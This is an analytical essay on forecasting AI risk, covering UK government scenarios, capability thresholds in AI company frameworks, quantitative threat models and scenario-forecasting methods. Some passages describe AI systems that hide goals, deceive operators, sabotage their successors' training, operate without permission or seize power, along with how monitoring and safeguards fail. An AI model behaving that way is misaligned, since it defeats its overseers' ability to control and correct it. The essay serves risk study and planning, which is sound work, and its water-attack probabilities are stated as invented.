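There are several reasons not to add a scenario. All the summer's incidents happened in testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately lowered. Narayan said existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. Officials have little evidence for estimating how likely a serious incident is. The register might also cover the consequences already, since people without water need tankers whether a criminal or an AI agent cut off the supply.

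Narayan's reassurance is weaker than it sounds, because he also said the affected organisations had all met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions. Other organisations that meet those standards may therefore be vulnerable too.

The objection about duplication is stronger, but it covers only part of the response. Tankers don't stop an agent that is still running, so someone may have to order a foreign company to shut down a model, find copies on rented computers, or disconnect a service that hospitals depend on. Officials could decide in advance who has the authority to do each of these things, but they would need a scenario to do so. That is a good reason to add an acute AI entry, as long as it focuses on these decisions instead of repeating the cyberattack scenarios. It should probably have more than one version, because a single scenario could narrow planners' thinking, as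 the influenza scenario did before Covid-19.

The government has started preparing without waiting for an entry in the register. It has committed £115 million to two programmes, one of which will build a capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In October it announced work on how to respond to such incidents and how organisations should report near misses. It is also considering strengthening a cyber security bill to deal with loss of control. The Prime Minister has given the AI minister a seat in cabinet (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). These steps may improve the central response, but a hospital still needs to know what to plan for, and a register entry would be an obvious way to tell it.

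### An AI risk assessment that ended in 2025

In 2023 British officials began two very different assessments of AI. One, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, deliberately used a short horizon. Officials explained that AI was advancing quickly, experts disagreed about how to measure it, and models could do so many things that the risks were hard to assess.

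The assessment expresses many of its judgements in words that stand for ranges of probability, such as "unlikely" for 25–35% and "highly unlikely" for 10–20%. Enough time has passed to check several of these judgements, mostly against evidence the government itself collected in 2026.

| Judgement for the period to 2025 | Stated probability | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI will fully automate computer hacking | Unlikely (25–35%) | It did not, but Anthropic reported a spying campaign in 2025 that was 80–90% automated |
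| Open models will be more capable than the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | They were not, but they matched them after about three months |
| The pace of development will slow | Unlikely (25–35%) | It did not |
| Criminals will use generative AI to create novel malware | "Less likely", with no range | Hard to grade without knowing what it was less likely than |
| Threats that nobody anticipated will emerge | Almost certain (95–100%) | Hard to imagine this being wrong |

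The assessment did well on the three judgements that are clear enough to grade, but three are far too few to test calibration. Its deadline is also a little vague, because the title covers risks "to 2025" while one passage refers to the next 18 months, which would end in spring 2025 if counted from autumn 2023.

The 2023 assessment was less useful for preparation. Its forecast that full automation of hacking was unlikely by 2025 was correct, but it covered only about two years. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was finding thousands of unknown software flaws. A security manager who needed three years to replace old systems would have needed a forecast that reached 2026 when she read the assessment. An estimate of when automated hacking would become more likely than not would have been less reliable, but she could have planned around it.

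The short horizon also affected which risks officials described. The main ones were hacking, disinformation, help with weapons, and organisations using AI carelessly. Officials mentioned that unpredictable AI systems could create unanticipated risks, but they had no scenario for an agent that escapes its test environment. This omission was reasonable for an assessment ending in 2025, since the incidents Narayan described came the following summer.

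### Five futures for 2030

The other product, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), has a longer horizon and makes no predictions. The Office wrote it quickly for an international AI safety summit in November 2023 and warned that parts might soon be out of date.

The scenarios started from five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how much countries would cooperate. With two extreme outcomes for each, there were 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Removing those that made little sense left 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative.

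The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the earlier set of scenarios in June 2026. The new scenarios fall into three groups, according to whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates dramatically. In the mildest, "Slow Burn", AI changes less than people expected. In the most extreme, "Take-Off", leading AI systems have hidden goals and control over critical systems, while the United States and China race each other.

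The Office gives no likelihood for any of the scenarios. They are broad so that every department can use them, and they leave out any action by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies against them. To avoid going out of date, they describe outcomes, such as which mental tasks people still do better than AI, instead of advances in particular models.

The scenarios are specific about some things, though. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows after 2028 and a fall in the market that year causes many start-ups to collapse. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms human experts at virtually all mental tasks from 2029. Dates like these are the kind of detail forecasters most often get wrong. They make the stories easier to follow, but a department shouldn't build a timetable around them.

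Departments are supposed to add the detail they need. The Department of Health and Social Care did this by interviewing clinicians, regulators and AI experts about what the scenarios would mean for patients and staff. It used three of the five scenarios, leaving out the two in which AI progress slows, because it mainly wanted to know how the health system should use advanced AI.

This is a good way to make a broad scenario specific, but it relies on an unstated forecast. The Office gave no probabilities, and the health department in effect planned as though a slowdown had zero probability. If progress slows, a plan that relies on AI to read scans could leave hospitals with too few radiologists. Even a rough likelihood for each scenario would have made that assumption easier to question.

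### Changing the scenarios while keeping the date

When the Office revised the scenarios, it kept the end date at 2030 but changed much of the content. An annex matches each new scenario to its closest predecessor. The scores run from 1 to 5.

| 2024 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption falls from 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1 |
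| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1, and global cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Augmented Growth | A new, more positive scenario takes its place, and "Take-Off" absorbs its themes |

The Government Office for Science now seems to expect stronger AI in the "Wild West" future than it did in 2024, although the scores in that row could suggest weaker AI. The Office measures each score against the present and the time remaining, so a capability score of 1 in the 2026 set still means AI much stronger than that of 2026. In both 2026 scenarios with that score, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts at cyber security. In the 2024 set, a score of 1 meant that AI had improved "somewhat since the early 2020s".

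The lowest future in the original set therefore became implausible in about two and a half years. The Office did not make a forecasting error, because it never said how likely that future was. But a department that found in 2024 that a policy worked in every scenario could no longer rely on that result. A broad set of scenarios protects planners only while the real future stays within its range, so they have to keep checking whether it does.

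The 2024 predecessor of "Take-Off" had a safety score of 4 and described a system that might be impossible to evaluate fully. The 2026 version has a score of 1 and describes a system that deceives its operators and sabotages developments that could limit it. The Office made this change partly by merging two older scenarios, so it doesn't necessarily mean that officials now consider such a system more likely.

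Keeping 2030 as the end date lets officials compare the two versions to see how their predecessors' view of that year changed, and in 2030 they can compare both with what happened. But the horizon shrinks as 2030 approaches. The original scenarios looked about six years ahead, from January 2024 to the start of 2030, while the revision looked only about three and a half. The Office's guidance recommends at least five years, and generally ten to twenty.

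A short outlook to 2040 follows each scenario. For "Slow Burn", the Office warns that slower progress could leave institutions surprised by a later breakthrough. For "Take-Off", it describes AI systems taking extreme measures to keep or gain power, which at worst could threaten humanity's existence. These passages cover some of the document's most serious possibilities in only a few paragraphs. They might prompt an official to ask questions about 2040, but she couldn't use them to decide what to build.

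### Beyond five years

Other official work on AI also looks only a few years ahead. The Government Office for Science cites a 2025 assessment of AI and cyber threats to 2027 by the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber security agency, and a 2026 paper by Hobbs and colleagues for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, on how AI might develop through 2030. These short horizons are understandable because AI changes so quickly. A department can commission a new assessment in two years, but by then it will have lost time it could have spent building what it needs for later risks.

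The UK's public assessments are least helpful for planning protective measures that take years to put in place. Suppose that in December 2026 an official wants money for a four-year replacement of water companies' vulnerable control systems. The National Risk Register gives a likelihood for attacks over a two-year period, which ends well before the new systems would be working. The scenarios for 2030 describe conditions closer to those the new systems would face, but without probabilities. The Chronic Risks Analysis gives neither a date nor a probability.

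She has to estimate the later risk herself, or argue for the money without an estimate. The government could help by publishing a rough range for the chance of a major attack between 2028 and 2035, and the assumptions behind it. Long-range forecasts of attacks are unlikely to be very accurate, and officials would have to revise the range often. In 2026 alone, one well-known AI forecaster's expectations moved by more than the four years the replacement would take. But anyone who approves or rejects the project is already making a judgement about those years, and a published range would at least let others check that judgement.

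## How AI companies build threat models for capability thresholds

Government planners usually have to argue about years, because budgets run in years. AI companies mostly avoid dates and rely on capability thresholds. A company makes an *if-then commitment* when it says which safeguards it will have in place if a model reaches a threshold. The *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, traces the first company frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs. Companies use threat models to decide where to put each threshold.

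### From a harm to a threshold

AI companies use different terms but follow roughly the same procedure. Each company chooses a harm, describes who might cause it and what steps they would take, and looks for the step where AI would help most. It then sets a threshold at that step, chooses tests for it, and decides which safeguards a model needs once it passes the tests.

In the invented water attack, 1.2 million people lose their supply for nine days. The attackers are criminals with ordinary computer skills who have to succeed at four steps. These probabilities are made up.

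| Step | Chance without AI | Chance with a capable AI | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Get into the maintenance firm's office network | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| Get from there into the water companies' control systems | 0.02 | 0.4 | 20 times |
| Stop the treatment works | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 times |
| Keep them stopped for nine days | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.25 times |

Without AI, the group succeeds in about one attempt in 1,000. With AI, it succeeds in about one in 21, or 48 times as often, and most of the increase comes from the second step. So the company might set its threshold at a model that can get from an office network into a well-protected control network without human guidance.

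That threshold isn't specific to criminals, water or England, so a model that reached it could equally help someone attack a hospital. The AI company needs a detailed scenario to find the dangerous step, but can then discard most of the details. The planner who bought water tankers did the reverse, keeping the scenario's consequences and ignoring most of its causes.

The test might be a simulated network with a protected section. A model can look more dangerous than it is if nobody is defending the network, or safer than it is if the testers don't help it do its best. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early tests lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of badly underestimating a model was low.

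The right safeguards depend on the actor. To stop criminals, a company can make its model refuse their requests, watch for misuse and close their accounts. These measures don't help against a government that steals the model's weights. A model that attacks a network without being told to needs different controls, because there is no malicious user to ban.

### What gets a threshold

Four of the best-known frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. OpenAI's is the oldest, but OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of how the company manages its most serious risks.

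| Framework | Harms with thresholds | How a harm qualifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI with the wrong goals, automated research | It could be catastrophic, for example by threatening humanity's existence or destabilising global systems |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | It meets five criteria, including being measurable |
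| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined area for AI research and AI with the wrong goals | A model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm |
| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | Meta can describe a catastrophic outcome that the model might lead to |

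The water attack falls within a risk area that three of the companies track, but Anthropic has no threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks. This is surprising, given how many software flaws its Claude Mythos Preview has found. Anthropic says its policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it deals with other concerns through its usage rules and research on AI's effects on society.

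An attack that shut down three water companies would also be too small for OpenAI to track for its own sake. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But a model that could carry out that attack could probably help with something worse.

The thresholds also differ in how specific they are. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons describes the attackers (a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs), the help they would otherwise need (one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists) and the harm (at least as bad as Covid-19). It doesn't specify a weapon, a target or a year. OpenAI's top cyber threshold, "Critical", is almost entirely about what the model can do. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a Critical model can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a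 person guiding each step.

Anthropic has made its plans for future safeguards less specific. Its first policy attached a list of required controls to each level of capability. It now thinks such lists are too rigid, and recommends that a developer whose model crosses a threshold make "a strong argument" that the risk is under control. It still lists the protections it uses today. Being specific only about current protections is sensible, since nobody in 2023 could have known which controls would work on the models of 2026. But Anthropic concedes that companies may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to make one than a promise to install a specific control.

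Anthropic has weakened its commitment to pause development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy required the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to carrying out those recommendations on its own. It argued that if careful companies pause, the least careful ones will set the pace.

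Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That condition will rarely hold if the leading companies stay within a couple of months of each other. Other companies have kept some version of the promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve companies' policies, including Anthropic's.

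### How far ahead the companies look

None of these thresholds has a date, but a company's testing schedule implies a forecast horizon. If it tests every six months, its conclusions have to stay true for six months.

In its first policy, Anthropic also set a safety margin. It wanted its tests to detect danger while a threshold was still a sixfold increase in *effective compute* away. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in efficiency. A footnote to the current policy gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months. If progress doubles in speed, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and the margin lasts five months, so a fixed margin gives safety teams less warning when they are likely to be busiest.

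Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. In one area it had not designed its tests to establish the margin, and it didn't think the science of testing was good enough to determine the right margin. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, because three months had left teams too little time to improve the tests.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. METR estimates that AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, or grow about threefold in six months, so a report could be badly out of date before the next one appears. Anthropic partly solves this by promising an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

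Google DeepMind revises its whole framework at least once a year, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). If time horizons kept doubling at the same rate, they would grow tenfold between annual revisions. But the company also runs early-warning tests, and Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold.

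Forecasts of when AI will reach the next threshold can also change quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the time horizon of AI hacking was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. A company that thought dangerous hacking ability was three doublings away would have expected it in 24 months on the first estimate and about 14 on the second. Newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview, did better than the institute had projected.

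### The threshold Anthropic kept rewriting

Anthropic has had particular trouble with its threshold for AI that automates AI research. The company worries that such AI could speed up progress so much that every other danger arrives before anyone is ready.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: AI that can fully automate entry-level research, and AI that dramatically speeds up progress |
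| 3.0, February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same doubling, explicitly measured by what AI can do and not by how productive researchers are |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic observes or expects a doubling, automation is plausibly a large part of the cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further |

Models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost would also cross the current threshold.

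The entry-level test became hard to use as models approached that level. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. The April change settled an ambiguity between doubling researchers' output and doubling the pace of progress. The two can differ because researchers may still have to wait for computing power.

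The July change dealt with a case in which a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI systems doing research exactly make up the loss. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, yet progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, which is supposed to detect the start of a runaway process. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

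Each change is defensible, but a company that profits from its models was redefining the threshold as those models approached it. Even under the new definition, it was hard to tell whether they had crossed it. In August, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators showed progress accelerating by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

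On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A company trying to delay the trigger would be unlikely to do this. Acting on expectations makes sense, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research that caused it has happened, and Anthropic says it has missed such an acceleration before. But it also makes the decision depend on a forecast, which a capability threshold was supposed to avoid. Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, so outsiders can't tell how much time is left.

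### Whether the safeguards are ready

Some safeguards take longer to build than the warning a threshold gives.

One of Anthropic's planned measures for automated research is an internal team or system that is better at finding *jailbreaks*, ways to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it set this goal in February 2026 for its protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic finished the work seven and a half months later, on 6 October 2026, five weeks before it declared the threshold met. If the work had taken until its target date of 1 January 2027, it would have been finished seven weeks after that declaration.

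OpenAI had less warning with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. Four weeks later, on 3 September, OpenAI released Astra as its first model rated Critical. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring among the new protections. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers at first, then extend access to more people working on defence.

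Four weeks is a short time to build strong protections, although OpenAI may have begun some of them earlier. Unlike most planners, OpenAI could also have delayed the model's public release if the protections had been late. A delay doesn't remove the risk of someone stealing the model or of the model misbehaving inside the company, which is why OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against Critical capabilities even during development.

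Independent tests broadly supported the rating but gave different impressions of how suddenly the danger appeared. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports tests on its hardest simulated company network. Both models broke in unaided in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so real attacks would probably be harder. The institute still concluded that the results supported the Critical rating for both models.

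*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, shows a more gradual improvement. On its hard challenges, which involve real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group. A company relying only on the first kind of test would have seen no success and then complete success, while the second kind might have given some warning.

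A water company's defenses might not be ready in time even if OpenAI's safeguards were, because the company has to prepare for the day when criminals can download a similar model and remove its safeguards. In 2025, downloadable models were six to ten months behind the best ones on cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a smaller gap in 2026. If the lag is six months, a downloadable equivalent of Astra would arrive in March 2027. A water company that began a four-year replacement of its control systems when OpenAI made its August announcement would finish in August 2030, more than three years late. AISI warns that downloadable models may not match the most recent jumps as quickly, but the lag would have to be about four years for the water company to finish in time.

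Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company discovered an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block dangerous chemical and biological requests. These classifiers are programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. The company had identified the right danger in its threat model and chosen a suitable safeguard, but during those months the protection was weaker than a reader of the plan would have assumed.

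### A low risk, as of July

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also assesses the risk that the company's models would cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging the training of their successors. It uses eight claims to argue that the models probably can't do much in secret, that they are unlikely to have seriously harmful goals, and that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the damage if they had such goals. It rates the risk as low, up from "very low" in Anthropic's previous report.

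Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review but removed nothing.

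How long a low risk rating stays valid depends on the reason for it. A rating based on models' limited ability stops being valid when they gain that ability. METR published the review on 20 October, 97 days after the models it concerned. At METR's estimated rate of doubling, time horizons would have grown by about 85% in that time. This doesn't show that the risk had risen, because the ability to work for a long time isn't the same as the ability to deceive people. But a rating based on limited ability needs to be rechecked often.

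Anthropic expected to begin with arguments like this one. Its policy allows a company to rely heavily on its models' limited capabilities as evidence of safety while the risk is "merely plausible", and recommends adding evidence about monitoring and the models' goals as the risk becomes harder to rule out. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, this additional evidence was not yet strong enough to support the safety argument. Researchers need time to improve it, and a report that covers only today's models gives little indication of whether they will do so before the argument from limited capabilities fails.

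### What the EU asks companies to forecast

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, addresses this problem more directly. Companies can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta has refused.

Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to write scenarios for each *systemic risk* they identify, meaning a large-scale risk from the most advanced models. The companies choose the number of scenarios and their level of detail, provided that both are appropriate. They then use the scenarios to model how the harm could happen and estimate its probability and severity, in numbers or words.

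Companies also divide each risk into tiers, which work much like capability thresholds, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. Companies have to justify it and explain their assumptions, and may draw on surveys and joint forecasts. A security team could use the estimate to decide when to start work on a measure that takes years.

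Estimating the probability of reaching a threshold by each of several dates seems a good compromise between a threshold with no date and a scenario that names a single year. A company might estimate a 20% chance of reaching the next tier within a year and a 60% chance within three. If the protections take eighteen months to build, it should probably start now. The forecast will often be wrong, but a company that refuses to make one still has to choose when to start.

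The public may learn little from these forecasts. Companies give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only where that is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment included forecasts of how future models would perform. Anthropic said its redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. This is a fair reason to hide the technical details, but a rough date for the next threshold would reveal much less and help the water companies.

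### Putting numbers on the steps

Some researchers turn threat models into numerical estimates of harm. For the water attack, the simplest estimate multiplies the number of groups, the attempts each makes per year, the share of attempts that succeed and the damage per success. Suppose 20 groups each make one attempt every two years, 4.8% of attempts succeed, and each success causes £400 million in damage. The expected damage is £192 million a year.

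None of these inputs is known precisely. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that each is between about a third of her estimate and three times it. If her errors are unrelated, and about as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by it, the 90% range for the answer runs from about £21 million to £1.7 billion. A safeguard that halves the risk for £5 million a year is worth buying anywhere in that range. Whether one that costs £200 million is worth buying depends on where in the range the true figure lies. If the same mistake affects all four inputs, the true range is wider.

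SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published nine models of this kind for AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Its researchers divided each attack into steps, then asked experts, and language models simulating experts, how an AI model with a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, their success rate and the damage. They gave each answer a range and combined the ranges by simulation. Tying the estimates to benchmarks lets analysts update them when a new AI model comes out, but only while benchmark scores still reflect differences between models. By the end of 2025, AI had already scored 82% on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks the researchers used.

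In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI and biological risk, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, a condition that resembles a capability threshold. With stronger safeguards, it fell back to 0.4%. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to match the team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Although their dates were off by at least five years, their conditional estimates were still usable. Those estimates may also be wrong, and because such epidemics are rare, it will take a long time to find out.

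### Harms without a threshold

Threat models are only useful for dangers that somebody thought to include. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Five months later, Google DeepMind added thresholds for it, covering models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The two companies were looking at similar technology, so the difference came from their rules about which risks to include.

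The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists OpenAI's criteria for including a risk in its framework. The risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI told critics that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and that other parts of its safety work dealt with it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepts that society has to do part of the work against persuasion, but doesn't think that excuses OpenAI from doing its part.

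OpenAI has a reasonable case for a short list, because without a test for each threshold a company can't say when the safeguards are due. But a rule that a risk must be measurable favours dangers like hacking, which produces a clear success or failure, over dangers like a slow loss of trust. OpenAI does keep a second list of risks that need more research, so it can keep a harm there until someone works out how to test for it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, points out another problem with the short list, which is that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it has to be that its safeguards work.

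Independent assessors also leave out some risks. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026) summarises a METR study of whether AI agents at four leading companies could start operating without permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but not in a way that would be hard to stop. The study did not cover whether AI might weaken human control indirectly, for instance by gradually influencing decision-makers.

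Anthropic states that its threat modelling is sufficient as one of the eight claims in its August argument, so reviewers can at least challenge it. The company also says its policy was never meant to cover every concern. Companies can add thresholds as new dangers become clear, as Google DeepMind did for manipulation and Meta did for loss of control.

These replies work better for new dangers than for gradual ones. In the invented scenario of the early 2040s, officials slowly lose the ability to correct or replace the AI systems that do their administrative work. This could happen even if no model ever tested as dangerous, because the loss comes from many organisations relying on AI when few people can still do the work without it. A company can measure what its own model can do, but it has no test for whether a government department could manage without that model.

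## Methods that tie distant scenarios to near-term signs

A planner could look for early events that would make it more or less likely that officials lose control of their AI systems by the early 2040s, and decide in advance what to do if those events happen. She can't learn from any AI company's threshold whether officials are on course for that outcome. Researchers have developed several ways to choose such events, and flood planners have also tied real decisions to them.

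### Short questions about long stories

Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, proposed combining scenario planning with forecasting to give planners both a range of futures and some idea of how likely each one is. Planners first write the scenarios, then look for clusters of short-range questions whose answers would point towards one scenario or another. They revise their view of where the world is heading as the forecasts change.

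Convergence Analysis gives a good reason for starting with the scenarios. A planner needs to know which scenario is most likely only if her plan fails in some of them, so she can use the scenarios to work out which questions are worth forecasting.

Each question has to be clear enough to settle. Treasurers Roundtable's slides *Strategic Foresight* (2021) contrast "Will I fall in love?" with "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" Someone who could see the future could answer the second but might hesitate over the first. However, the second is a different question, because love and marriage don't always go together. Similarly, a planner who wants to know whether officials can still correct their AI systems might instead ask something she can check, such as whether the tax office reversed 90% of its AI's known mistakes within a month. Asking several such questions makes it less likely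 that one poor substitute will mislead her.

### Future indices

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, was already trying a version of this approach in 2020. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes three scenarios for 2025. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions between the United States and China rise and the AI industry declines. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions fall and the industry booms. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions rise and the industry grows.

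CSET broke each scenario into trends and chose measures for each trend. It used a statistical formula to project each measure from its past values, and asked its crowd of about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, to predict the measure's future value. The *trend departure* is the gap between the crowd's forecast and the projection, divided by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval. For example, the crowd expected US-China trade of $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 142/156, or about 0.9.

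Trade was one of four measures of tension. The others were visas for Chinese people with exceptional abilities (1.1), American public opinion of China (0.5) and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace (0). The average was 0.6. The table shows this and the other trends, and whether each counted for or against a scenario.

| Trend | Departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
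| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US-China tensions | +0.6 | For | Against | For |
| Defence spending on AI research | +0.2 | For | Against | For |
| Commercial spending on AI research | +0.2 | Against | For | For |
| Migration of skilled workers | −0.3 | For | Against | Not used |
| Remote software work | +5.2 | Against | For | Not used |

Page and colleagues concluded that the two tense scenarios were the most likely. But a simple average of the rows would put "Virtually Integrated" first, at about 0.9, because of a single measure of remote jobs taken during the pandemic. They declined to average at this level because that would magnify any errors in how they had chosen and weighted the trends. This was sensible, but the last step, from the trends to a scenario, still relied on their judgement.

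CSET later checked the crowd's accuracy on the first 16 of these questions to resolve. *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* reports that the crowd did better than the extended trends, although on some questions people were still forecasting after the period had begun. This result doesn't show that the measures pointed to the right scenario. "Tense Economic-Security Balance" looks closest to what happened, since by 2025 the AI industry was booming and relations with China were still tense, but a guess among the three scenarios would have had a one in three chance of picking it.

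Newer versions of the method try to make it more useful to decision-makers. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) describes how the forecasting site Metaculus combines forecasts into a score from −100 to 100 for vague questions, such as how ready the world will be for artificial general intelligence in 2030. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman) adds two steps, in which analysts keep only the most informative questions and re-examine a scenario when a question's outcome contradicts the scenario's assumptions. It also recommends briefing policymakers in time for regular planning rounds. The approach is still exploratory, and there seems to be no evidence yet that it improves decisions.

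### Conditional trees

All these methods depend on choosing good questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters debated the risk of human extinction from AI for months, but their estimates did not converge. The institute then asked people which earlier events would change their minds. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each.

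Interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. They brainstormed events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise their estimate a lot. They chose the best one, said how much it would change their estimate, and repeated the exercise for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070. The result is a *conditional tree*, a diagram whose branches show how the risk changes if an event happens or doesn't. Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of their ideas led to a top question.

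The researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions, adding exact conditions where they could. One expert worried that AI would deprive many people of control over their lives. The question based on this concern covers several outcomes by 2030, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or limiting internet access for more than 10% of a country's population for three months.

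Eight superforecasters screened the whole set, judging each question in about a minute. They then spent around 20 minutes on each of the most promising questions. Eleven experts who were worried about AI each answered a few of these.

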